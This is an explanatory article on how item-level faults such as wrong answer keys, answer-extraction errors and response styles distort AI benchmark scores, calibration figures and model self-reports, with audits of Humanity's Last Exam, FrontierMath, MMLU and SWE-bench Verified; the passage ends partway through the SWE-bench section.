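# How item-level validity problems affect AI benchmark scores and model self-reports

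## What are items, aggregate scores and model self-reports?

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks used to measure something about an AI model. Most evaluations of language models (programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that take in text and write text back) resemble a school exam. A tester asks the model hundreds or thousands of questions, grades the answers with software, and publishes a single number, such as "81% correct". A benchmark is a standard exam of this kind that many testers can reuse to compare models. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and policymakers rely on them for claims about what models can do.

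Testers also collect self-reports, which are a model's statements about itself. A model may state how sure it is of an answer, or rate its agreement with the statements in a personality questionnaire. Testers usually report these responses as a single combined score too.

An item is one question, task or questionnaire statement that is scored separately. Item-level data include each item, the model's response and the grade that response received. An aggregate score is any summary over many items, such as an accuracy or a questionnaire average. Any of the item-level records behind an aggregate score can be wrong, because a question may be ambiguous, its official answer may be false, or the software may misread the reply.

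*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, says that summary statistics are not enough on their own and tells testers to keep full logs. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, says that testers routinely discard these records once they have the totals. The paper comes with OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

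### One question on its way to an accuracy figure

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions. In the paper *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) printed the exact instructions they gave to the models and the grader, so we can follow one item from question to grade. Hummingbirds have a pair of small oval bones in the tendon sheet of a tail muscle, and one question asks how many paired tendons the bone supports, to be answered with a number.

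The person who wrote the question also supplied the answer key, which is the answer the benchmark treats as correct. If the key is false, the question is a wrong-key item, and a model that answers it correctly loses the mark. Expert reviewers looked at every question, but they did not have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. After later audits, Phan and colleagues put the rate of expert disagreement at 15.4% for the public questions. Disagreement does not prove that a key is false, but the selection procedure made it easy for wrong-key items to enter the benchmark. The organisers kept questions that leading models had failed, and a correct answer to a wrong-key item counts as a failure. Contamination, the exposure of a model to test items or their answers during training, can have the opposite effect and raise a score. A contaminated model can repeat the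 right number even if it could not otherwise answer the question about hummingbirds.

The harness is the software that sends items to a model, extracts its answers and records them. It sends each question with a request for an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. The model may decline to answer, or the run may crash. The company hosting the model may be serving a degraded copy, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes as hard to detect from aggregate results. Replies can also vary between runs, even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

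If a model replies with a paragraph of anatomy that ends in a number, that number has to be extracted before it can be scored. In Humanity's Last Exam, a second language model, the judge, reads the reply and copies out the final answer. Many other harnesses use a text pattern instead, such as one that looks for the words "answer is" and takes the letter after them. These patterns easily make mistakes. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a widely available pattern for maths problems that treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it, so it would read a German "1.000", which means one thousand, as 1.

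A record is a non-answer when it holds no usable response, because the model declined, the run failed or the software could not find the answer. Evaluations differ in what they store instead. The judge in Humanity's Last Exam writes "None", which counts as wrong. The harness in *ABCD* (2026) stores a randomly chosen letter, which looks like any other answer and is correct one time in ten on a ten-option question.

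The judge now compares the extracted answer with the key and returns yes or no. It has to recognise when two differently written formulas are equal, and it can mistake equal formulas for different ones or different formulas for equal ones. Its instructions also forbid it to solve the problem or to argue for any answer other than the key. This sensibly stops the judge from replacing the expert's view with its own, but it also means that grading will not expose a false key.

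Accuracy is the number of items marked correct divided by the number of items counted, and the tester must choose whether to count failed runs. If a model gets 500 of 2,500 questions right, its accuracy is 20%. If 100 of the runs crashed and the tester leaves them out, its accuracy is 20.8%.

### "90% sure"

The same reply includes the model's confidence in its answer, say 90%. A single confidence figure is hard to judge as right or wrong, but we can check whether about nine in ten of all the answers given with 90% confidence are correct. Calibration is how well stated confidence matches actual accuracy, and calibration error measures the gap. A model that writes "90%" beside ten answers and gets three of them right is off by 60 points. Phan and colleagues square the gaps, average them and take the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. In their first results, from early 2025, OpenAI's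 GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 89%.

Any error in how an answer is graded also affects the record of the model's confidence. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answered correctly and had good reason to be 90% sure is recorded as confidently mistaken. Confidence records can also be wrong when the key is right, because the judge is instructed to enter 100 if a reply states no confidence. A model that stated nothing is then recorded as completely certain, and on a test where nearly all answers are wrong, these records show a gap of close to 100 points between confidence and accuracy. Someone who sees only the final error cannot tell whether a model overstated its certainty or didn't state any.

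A model could also write "90%" after every question, hard or easy. If it happened to get 90% of them right, its calibration error would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to trust.

### One statement on a five-point scale

A questionnaire item has no answer key. For example, a scale meant to measure calmness might include the statement "I stay calm when plans change", with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). If the model answers 4, the harness stores 4, and the scale score is the mean over all the statements. Questionnaires often include reversed statements such as "I worry a lot", where agreement indicates less calmness. The software subtracts the answers to these from 6 before averaging, so a 5 becomes a 1.

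A programmer can forget the subtraction needed to score a reverse-worded item. The model can reply that it is an AI and has no plans, and a harness that then records the midpoint treats this refusal as if the model had chosen "neither agree nor disagree". It is also unclear whether a sentence about staying calm means the same thing for a language model as it does for the people psychologists wrote it for.

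A response style is a fixed way of answering that does not depend on what the item says. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) mentions a test of reasoning about data on which scores depended strongly on a habit of choosing "probably true" over "certainly true", whatever the item. A model with a similar habit might answer 4 to everything. On ten statements about calmness, its mean would be 4 if none were reversed, making it look calm, and 3 if five were reversed, making it look average. Neither mean measures calmness. Response screening would catch this, because the tester checks whether the answers depend on the content of the items before interpreting the summary.

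### Validity belongs to an interpretation

Even without the mechanical faults described so far, a total score can mislead, because people rarely care about the particular questions on a test. *Validity*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook on AI measurement, gives the example of a reader who concludes that a model has strong reasoning ability because it answered 430 of 500 questions correctly. Reasoning ability is a construct, meaning an ability or trait that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly.

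The idea of construct validity arose in the early 1950s, when a committee of the American Psychological Association had to decide what publishers should investigate before releasing a psychological test. A hiring test should predict job performance, so its scores can be compared with performance. A test of anxiety has no such standard for comparison. Cronbach and Meehl, who worked on the problem for the committee, imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation itself needs no defence, but the claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs further evidence, because the test might instead measure, for example, academic ambition. If ambition were the cause, an economic threat should produce a different result from a failed exam.

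Construct validity is the degree to which such evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of its construct. The same test can therefore be valid for one interpretation and invalid for another. Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) extended this principle to every kind of score, including questionnaire scores, and to the actions that people base on scores. In the textbook's example, 430 correct answers may be good evidence that the model can handle more questions of the same sort. They are weaker evidence that it reasons well, and weaker still that it would be useful in a hospital. Wrong answer keys undermine all three interpretations, while a narrow choice of topics undermines only the last two.

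Messick describes two ways a score can fail to measure its construct. The test may be too narrow, as when a "reasoning" benchmark contains only arithmetic word problems. Scores may also vary for irrelevant reasons, such as difficult wording in a test of subject knowledge, some test-takers' earlier exposure to the material, or response style. Many of the faults described above cause this second problem when they affect some models more than others.

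The psychologist Denny Borsboom places validity in the test rather than in the interpretation of its scores. He defines a test as valid for a construct if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores, which makes validity a fact about the test and the world, regardless of what anyone has argued. The textbook chapter uses Borsboom's view to define validity and Messick's to explain how to establish it. The dispute matters less than it might seem for someone reading a benchmark score. Even on Borsboom's account, a claim of validity has to name the construct, and the total score alone cannot show that the test is valid, because quite different causes can produce identical scores.

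Reliability is the consistency of a score across items, repetitions or graders. It is separate from validity, but it is easier to check and easy to mistake for validity. The chapter describes a coding benchmark with very stable rankings whose questions came from a popular tutorial site. The top models were those that had trained on that site, so their scores were consistent but reflected memorization.

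### What a total leaves out

The grid below is a made-up example with three models and six true-or-false items. Items 1 to 3 are about chemistry, and items 4 to 6 are about law. A 1 means the model's answer matched the answer key.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 6 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 of 6 |
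| Model C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 of 6 |

Models A and B both have 67% accuracy, but they never failed the same item. A answered all the chemistry items and a third of the law items correctly, while B answered two thirds of each correctly. A law firm would want to know about this difference, which the aggregate scores don't show.

On item 5, the model with the best record on the other five items fails, and the two weaker ones pass. Item discrimination is how well success on an item separates models with high overall scores from models with low ones. A common measure is the correlation between the item and the total on the remaining items. For item 5 it is −0.87, though three models are far too few to conclude anything from it. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* uses 66 models and real questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions across many subjects,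 and reports a value of 0.84 for one item and values near or below zero for others. A negative value is a reason to check the question and its answer key.

Accuracy weights every record equally, so every wrong grade enters the total. In this grid, a wrong grade can offset other errors, shift the level of all the scores, change the order of the models, or create a spurious pattern. Because the items are true-or-false, correcting a wrong answer key flips every grade in that item's column.

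If the keys to items 1 and 6 are both wrong, correcting them leaves all three totals unchanged. If only the key to item 2 is wrong, correcting it lowers each model's total by one mark and the order stays the same. If only the key to item 6 is wrong, correcting it gives A five marks, C four and B three, so B falls from a shared first place to last. Recording errors have also changed the ranking of real models. According to *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), Google's Gemma-3-27B appeared to beat Alibaba's Qwen-3-32B on MMLU when a text pattern extracted the answers, but human graders found the reverse.

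Suppose the answer keys to items 5 and 6 are both wrong. Model A then answered every item correctly, and its apparent weakness in law came from the faulty keys. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports a similar case. The harness failed to extract an answer from 97.99% of one small model's Korean replies, compared with 13.33% of its English ones, and counted the failures as wrong answers. Taken as a measure of knowledge, the resulting score would suggest that the model knew almost nothing in Korean. Better extraction rules brought the failure rate below 15% for every model. The researchers still attributed part of the original gap to the model's weaker command of Korean instructions, and after rescoring they judged that extraction was unlikely to be the main reason models ranked differently in the two languages.

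## When does averaging remove errors in single items, and when does it keep them?

When a benchmark score is averaged over many items, random error mostly cancels out, but error that consistently favours one direction remains. If a grader misjudges answers at random, as often in the model's favour as against it, most of the mistakes offset one another over 1,000 items and the mean is close to the true one. If the grader rejects every answer written as a fraction, the mean stays too low even on a longer test, because the added items bring more rejected fractions.

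### Errors that items share

An item's error is its recorded score minus the score that faultless recording would have given. Part of the error can be the same for every item, such as the effect of a badly formatted prompt. Another part can vary independently from item to item, such as a random slip in one reply. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so its square root is a typical distance. The variance of the shared part across runs of the test is t², and the variance of the independent part across items is s².

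The mean over N items contains the shared part in full, because the average of N copies of a number is that number. The independent parts partly cancel. The variance of their sum is Ns², and dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², which leaves s²/N. Together:

variance of the mean error = t² + s²/N

Suppose the error shared by all items, t, is typically 2 percentage points, and the independent error in each item, s, is typically 30. The typical error of the mean is then 3.6 points with 100 items, 2.1 with 2,500 and 2.0 with 10,000, and adding more items can't bring it below 2. A tester who counted only the independent error would estimate the error of the mean with 10,000 items as 0.3 points.

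*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) proposes weighting benchmark items unequally. This would change how much the items' independent errors affect the average, but as long as the weights add up to one, the error shared by all items would stay the same.

Shared errors can come from the test software. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) had language models answer the same questions up to 100 times and checked whether some questions tended to be right or wrong together. Twelve runs with a fresh random draw for every answer showed no detectable pattern. The pattern appeared in a run that used the same random numbers for all the questions in one pass, because a draw that tips one answer towards "B" also tips other answers towards "B". Putting the same worked examples before every question had a similar effect, and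 one model, Llama-3-8B, copied the answer letters from the examples.

Some tests have questions that come in groups, so the errors are neither fully shared nor fully independent. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage, so a model that misunderstands a passage may get several answers wrong. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated the standard error, the typical chance error in a mean, for models on this test. It was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 points when he accounted for the groups. The test was therefore about as informative as one with a ninth as many unrelated questions.

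Adding graders also can't remove the errors they share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models to judge how pairs of sentences relate and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation φ of 0.391. At that correlation, k judges carry as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges, or 2.18 for a panel of nine. Adding more similarly correlated judges can't raise this number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote matched the human majority on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Choosing more accurate judges may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors correlate more strongly among accurate models, as well as among models from the same developer.

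The variance formula describes how errors scatter around their average, which may not be zero. Wrong answer keys usually lower a good model's score, and a longer test does not reduce this effect, even if the wrong keys occur independently across items.

### What wrong keys do to accuracy

Let p be the fraction of items with a wrong key. Let a be a model's accuracy on the sound items, and let g be the rate at which its answers match the wrong keys on the others. Out of 1,000 items, the sound ones yield 1,000(1 − p)a marks and the wrong-key ones yield 1,000pg. The recorded accuracy A is therefore:

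A = (1 − p)a + pg

A model that is always right has a = 1 and g = 0, so it scores 1 − p. If one key in ten is wrong, it scores 90%, and a model can exceed that ceiling only by matching wrong keys. *TamilEOT* (2026) calculates such a ceiling for a test of whether software can tell that a Tamil speaker on the phone has finished talking. Based on one listener's check of 197 clips, it estimates that 97.1% of the labels are correct. A score much above that would mean a model was reproducing the labellers' mistakes. The best model scored 86.13%, so label errors were not yet what limited its score.

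The recorded gap between two models is (1 − p) times the difference in a, plus p times the difference in g. If both models match wrong keys equally often, the second term is zero, so with p = 0.10 a true gap of 3 points is recorded as 2.7.

The gap shrinks further on true-or-false items, because a model that gets such an item wrong matches a wrong key. If the model is as accurate on these items as on the others, g is 1 − a. This multiplies the gap by 1 − 2p, reducing it from 3 points to 2.4. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, derive the same factor for classifiers that choose between two labels. The better classifier is still expected to score higher if each label is more likely right than wrong and label errors are independent of the classifiers' errors.

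Dorner and Hardt prove that if the aim is only to find the better of two classifiers, and the budget is large enough, it is better to collect one label each for more items than several labels each for fewer. Benchmark builders often collect several labels per item and take the majority view. In a rough calculation, collecting three labels per item instead of one widens the expected gap between the classifiers' scores by a factor of at most 1.5, while labelling three times as many items reduces the noise by a factor of √3, about 1.73. The result does not apply to measuring how accurate a classifier is, since noisy labels still distort that figure. It can also fail if the label errors systematically favour the worse classifier.

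### How the weaker model can come out ahead

Here is a made-up test of 1,000 items on which the errors do favour the worse model. One key in ten is wrong.

| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on sound items (a) | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Rate of matching wrong keys (g) | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Marks from 900 sound items | 855 | 828 |
| Marks from 100 wrong-key items | 2 | 32 |
| Recorded accuracy (A) | 0.857 | 0.860 |

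The stronger model scores 27 more marks than the weaker one on the sound items but 30 fewer on the others, so it trails by 0.3 points overall. With only 1,000 items, that gap is well within chance, and a careful tester would call the models tied. If the same gap held over a million items, the chance error would be tiny, and the tester would confidently conclude that the weaker model is better. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) makes the same point about using AI judges to compare two versions of a product, where adding tasks makes a biased estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. If the judge is equally accurate on both versions, the measured difference shrinks but keeps its sign, but otherwise the sign can flip.

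A reversal needs a large difference in g. With p = 0.10, the weaker model's g must exceed the stronger model's by more than nine times the gap in a, which is 27 points here. If only 3% of the keys were wrong, the difference would have to be about 97 points, which is almost impossible.

Memorisation can produce a high g because a contaminated model can return the stored answer even when it is false. If the weaker model memorised 30% of the answer key and gives the false answer on 3% of the remaining wrong-key items, then g = 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.03 ≈ 0.32. Memorisation also inflates its accuracy on the sound items. With 30% of those answers memorised, it needs to solve only about 89% of the others to reach 0.92, so on new questions it would trail the stronger model by 6 points instead of 3.

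In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) studied reward models, which score other models' answers, on tests of picking the better answer. One model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, had an unusually high g. On the items they had flagged as having wrong keys, it matched the key 78% of the time, against 38% for its peers. With p = 0.10, a difference of that size would add 4 points to accuracy. The model's training data came from public collections that overlap with the sources of these tests, so it may have seen the items. Its developers or their data may also have become tuned to the benchmarks in some other way, and we can't tell which from the answers alone.

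A model can have a high g without any leak, for example if it makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key. In less suspicious cases g seems to vary less. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrected faulty questions and keys in Humanity's Last Exam. Seven models scored between 8% and 20% on the original versions of those items. These scores only roughly measure g, because some of the faults were in the questions rather than the keys.

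Averaging over several benchmarks does not always remove these errors either. Land and Bikel traced some wrong answer keys to older datasets that later benchmarks had copied, sometimes into many variants of one question. A model that gives the original wrong answer then gains marks on each copy.

### Label errors in image tests

In 2021 researchers knew much more about wrong labels in training data than in tests. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten widely used image, text and audio test sets for wrong labels. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five crowd workers reviewed each one, or each of a sample in the largest sets. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. They estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3% across the ten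 sets, with rates ranging from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to 10.12% for QuickDraw (sketches). The rate for ImageNet (photographs) was about 6%.

Correcting the ImageNet labels left the ranking of 34 models largely unchanged. Northcutt and colleagues then scored the same models on only the images for which most workers had agreed on a different label. NASNet, a large model, ranked first on these images under the original labels but 29th under the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small model, went from last to first. In the terms used above, the large models had a high g.

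These images made up only 2.9% of the test, too few to outweigh the differences between models on the rest. To simulate a test with more of them, the researchers increased their weight in the average. When they count for 9%, ResNet-18 scores higher than the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, but ResNet-50 still scores higher on the original labels, so a company using the original labels would choose the wrong model.

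Northcutt and colleagues suggest two explanations. Large models may be better at learning the labellers' systematic mistakes, or developers may have kept the designs that happened to score well against the original labels. The way the errors were found may also explain some of the reversal. The algorithm relied on the predictions of a ResNet-50, and a label was corrected only when people preferred the ResNet-50's prediction to the official label. That would favour ResNet-50 and similar models, which did rise to the top. The study's estimate of the label error rate is probably too low, because experts found problems with 16% of the labels in a sample of images that the algorithm had not flagged.

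### When a shared error cancels

In a questionnaire, a response style is an error that the items share. If five of the calmness scale's ten statements are reversed, a model that answers 5 to everything scores 5 on each ordinary statement and 1 on each reversed one. Its mean is (25 + 5)/10 = 3, the middle of the scale.

The bias cancels because reverse-scoring gives it opposite signs in the two halves. This is an advantage when the bias is milder. Without bias, a respondent whose true level is 4 would answer 4 to the ordinary statements and 2 to the reversed ones. If this person always agrees one point too much, the answers become 5 and 3. Reverse-scoring leaves the 3 unchanged, so the mean is 4, which is correct. This works only if exactly half the statements are reversed. With three reversed statements out of ten, the model that always answers 5 would score 3.8 and look fairly calm.

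That model's answers, however, reflected only the bias, so averaging had no content to recover, and the mean of 3 only makes the model look moderate. The problem is visible in the item-level data, where its scored answers average 5 on one half of the items and 1 on the other. A moderate respondent would average about 3 on both. Even this comparison would not detect a model that answers 3 to everything.

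*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) similarly uses opposed statements to test models on facts, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both has made a mistake, which a tester can see without an answer key. On a test with equal numbers of true and false claims, a model that accepts everything scores 50%, the same as a coin toss. The check misses a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those two answers are consistent with each other. Opposed items on a questionnaire likewise miss a model that consistently describes itself as calmer than it is.

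### Correlations between noisy measures

Researchers often want to know whether two scores go together, such as a benchmark score and performance at work. Independent errors that fade from a mean do not fade from a correlation in the same way. They spread the points on both axes, and the correlation looks weaker than it is. Statisticians call this attenuation. If a measure's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from real differences, and the errors in the two measures are unrelated, then:

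observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, gives an example about an AI program that answers customers' questions. Its developers measure the effect of each change to the program with an offline test and an experiment on real customers. On the test, the real effects have a variance of 4 and the measurement error has a variance of 1, so the reliability is 4/5 = 0.8. In the customer experiment, the real effects and the error have equal variance, so the reliability is 0.5. If the true correlation is 0.77, the developers will observe about 0.77 × √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.49. Squaring the correlations gives the share of variation in customer outcomes that the test explains, which appears to be 24% but is really 60%.

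Including more program changes in the analysis will not help, because the observed correlation settles at 0.49. The developers need to measure each change more precisely, for example by using more test items and more customers. They can also divide the observed correlation by the square root in the formula, but this correction requires accurate reliability estimates. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that clustered errors can raise Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability that depends on how closely items agree. If the reliability estimate is too high, the correction will be too small.

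Errors that the two measures share have the opposite effect and inflate the correlation. Suppose a group of models answers two questionnaires on unrelated traits, neither with reversed statements, and the models differ in how readily they agree with any statement. If that tendency accounts for half the variance of each score, the two scores will correlate at 0.5 even though the traits are unrelated. The attenuation correction would push the estimate further from the true value of zero.

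### Which summaries survive

The error in the level of a score is A − a = p(g − a), found by subtracting a from the accuracy formula. In the example above, the error is −9.3 points for the stronger model and −6 points for the weaker one. The other conditions follow from the formulas in the same way.

| Summary | Item errors do little harm when | What a longer test changes |
|---|---|---|
| Level of a benchmark score | p(g − a) is small compared with the precision needed | Less scatter, around the same wrong value |
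| Level of a questionnaire score | Ordinary and reversed statements balance, and the answers depend on content | Nothing, if the answers ignore content |
| Size of a gap | p is small and the models have similar g | Less scatter; the shrinkage stays |
| Ranking | For each pair, (1 − p) × the lead in a exceeds p × the deficit in g | Close pairs settle, sometimes in the wrong order |
| Correlation | Both measures are reliable and their errors are unrelated | Higher reliability; shared errors stay |

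Errors usually distort model rankings less than absolute scores, because an error that affects all models equally does not change their order. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* describes an extreme test of this, in which researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web material that resembles ImageNet only in size, and trained the main ImageNet models on it from scratch. The models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures, however, do not carry over even between similar datasets.

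Wrong answer keys are most likely to reverse the order of two models when their true scores are close. If one key in ten is wrong and no two models differ in g by more than 12 points, roughly the spread in the figures from Zhai and colleagues, a model with a true lead of 1.4 points will still score higher. Leads at the top of a leaderboard can be smaller than that. *AI Cartography* (2026) compares reported leaderboard positions with positions from a statistical model designed to filter out noise. The two orders have a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means identical. Yet only one of the models in the top 1% stayed there, compared with 64% of those in the bottom 1%. A model's place in the top 1% therefore depended heavily on how the scores were combined, but the filtered order is itself an estimate, so the reshuffling doesn't prove that the leaderboard had the wrong winners.

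## How far have faulty or leaked questions moved benchmark scores?

Fixing faulty questions has raised the scores of leading models by about 8 to 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam and may have doubled one model's score on part of a maths benchmark. In both cases testers scored the same models on the old and new versions, so the evidence is fairly direct. Leaked questions raise scores, but the effect is harder to measure because testers can't make a model forget a question and then retest it.

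### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished maths problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. When Epoch AI launched the benchmark, a second review found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It ultimately found errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The new version, released on 12 June, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

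According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI misstated one of the public sample problems. Several models correctly answered the question as printed but were marked wrong because the answer key was for the intended question.

Repairs to FrontierMath raised scores and left rankings broadly similar, according to the Epoch AI posts collected in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The gains were very uneven, judging by two OpenAI models on Tier 4. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 private problems (13%) on the old version, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. On the new version it solved eight of 41 (19.5%), according to LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a leaderboard that copies Epoch AI's data. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post, reports that the newer GPT-5.5 rose from about 35% to 72.5%.

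Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems, and GPT-5.5 may have gained so much because it could solve all of them once they were sound. Its earlier score of 35% on 48 problems is 17 correct answers, and its later score of 72.5% is 29 out of 40 (one of the 41 presumably went unscored), a gain of 12. However, the two scores come from separate runs, and the settings may have differed.

GPT-5 Pro gained much less. Removing seven bad problems accounts for about 2 points of its rise, because six solved problems out of the remaining 41 is 14.6%. The rest of the gain is two more solved problems, which could be chance. On the old version, it solved six problems in each of two runs, but not all the same six.

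A faulty problem lowers a model's score only if the model could have solved a sound version, so faulty problems could lower the stronger model's score more. On these figures, the two models were about 22 points apart on the old version and 53 points apart on the new one, and their order did not change.

The faults also limited how high any model could score. Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems, so a model that made no mistakes would have scored about 60% on the old version unless it matched some wrong answer keys. On the new version, LLM Reference lists OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 100% in a September 2026 run. Epoch AI's earlier *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled more than 100 runs on the old problems. Over 40% of those problems were faulty, so even a mathematician who made no mistakes might have scored below 70%.

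### Humanity's Last Exam

Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba checked all 2,500 items in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside specialists judged whether each question was well posed and whether its answer key was correct. Several models also attempted the questions repeatedly, which helped reviewers find items where the models' answers differed from the key. In-house experts made the final decision and passed 668 items unchanged.

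If an item looked repairable, two expert teams independently wrote corrections, and the in-house experts chose one or combined the two. This produced 1,143 repaired items. The other 689 remain uncertain, because experts disagreed or because the team lacked the specialist knowledge or references to decide.

One medical question, for example, described a patient with complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye. The original key placed the damage in the reticular formation, but the corrected key is the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nuclei. In every subject the team repaired, most answer faults were incorrect keys rather than vague or incomplete ones.

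The count of 1,143 overstates the effect on scores because some items needed a correction only to the worked solution, which isn't used in grading. Zhai and colleagues therefore also scored the models on only the items whose question or answer key had changed. The table shows accuracy in per cent on items without images.

| Model | All items, original | All items, repaired | Changed items, original | Changed items, repaired |
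|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

Zhai and colleagues report average gains of 7 to 10 points on the whole test and 30 to 40 points on the items with a faulty question or key. Each model's gain on the whole test is about a quarter of its gain on the changed items, which implies that the repairs changed the question or key of roughly one item in four.

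The repair did not change the order of the seven models on the whole test, except that Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max, previously tied, ended up 0.6 points apart. But the faults had exaggerated several gaps between models, whereas those on FrontierMath seem to have hidden part of one. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7.1 points to 4.9, and Qwen3-Max's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 5.1 to 1.8. The two leaders had scored 19% and 20% on the faulty versions of the changed items, compared with about 8% for the two weakest models, and this advantage mostly disappeared after the repair.

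On the changed items alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. Its lead there is 2.3 points on perhaps 600 items or fewer, so chance could explain it.

All seven models score higher on the repaired items than on the test as a whole, six of them clearly and Gemini 3 Pro slightly. Grok 4.1 gets 43% of the repaired items right, compared with 29% overall. The organisers' selection process probably explains much of the gap, since it let in easy questions with wrong answer keys. Some of the 689 uncertain items are probably faulty too and still lower the overall score.

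The repairs may be biased towards answers that models tend to give, since models proposed some of the corrections. However, the experts made the final decisions, and Qwen3-Max, which comes from the same company as the repair team, gained no more than competing models.

The repairs also lowered GPT-5.2's calibration error on the whole test from 45% to 36%, so some of the apparent overconfidence in its self-reports came from faults in the test.

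### MMLU in 2024

An earlier audit of MMLU shows that a benchmark's overall error rate can hide a much higher rate in one subject. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of the benchmark's 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contained an error. In virology the figure was 57%, and the answer key was wrong for about a third of the questions.

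Gema and colleagues also reported large changes in rank. When only sound virology questions counted, Llama 3.1 405B went from 16th place to joint first. But it was 16th among all the models on a public leaderboard and joint first among only ten, where it had previously been eighth. Only 43 of the 100 virology questions were sound, and the ten models got between 37 and 40 of them right (0.86 to 0.93), so the new order could easily be chance. Every model's score did rise substantially, from under 0.61 to over 0.85.

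### Coding tests that reject correct programs

A coding benchmark uses tests as its answer key. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks taken from problems that users reported in open-source Python projects. The model is given the report and the code from before the fix, and it has to change the code to solve the problem. The benchmark then runs tests that the model has not seen. Some come from the human programmers' original fix and check that the problem is gone, while others check that the rest of the program still works. A task counts as solved only if the model's code passes all of them.

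OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500 that seemed sound. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 tasks, each reviewed by at least six engineers, that found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one set of tests loaded a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had not asked for. One description covered a single bug in a function for modular roots, while the tests covered three.

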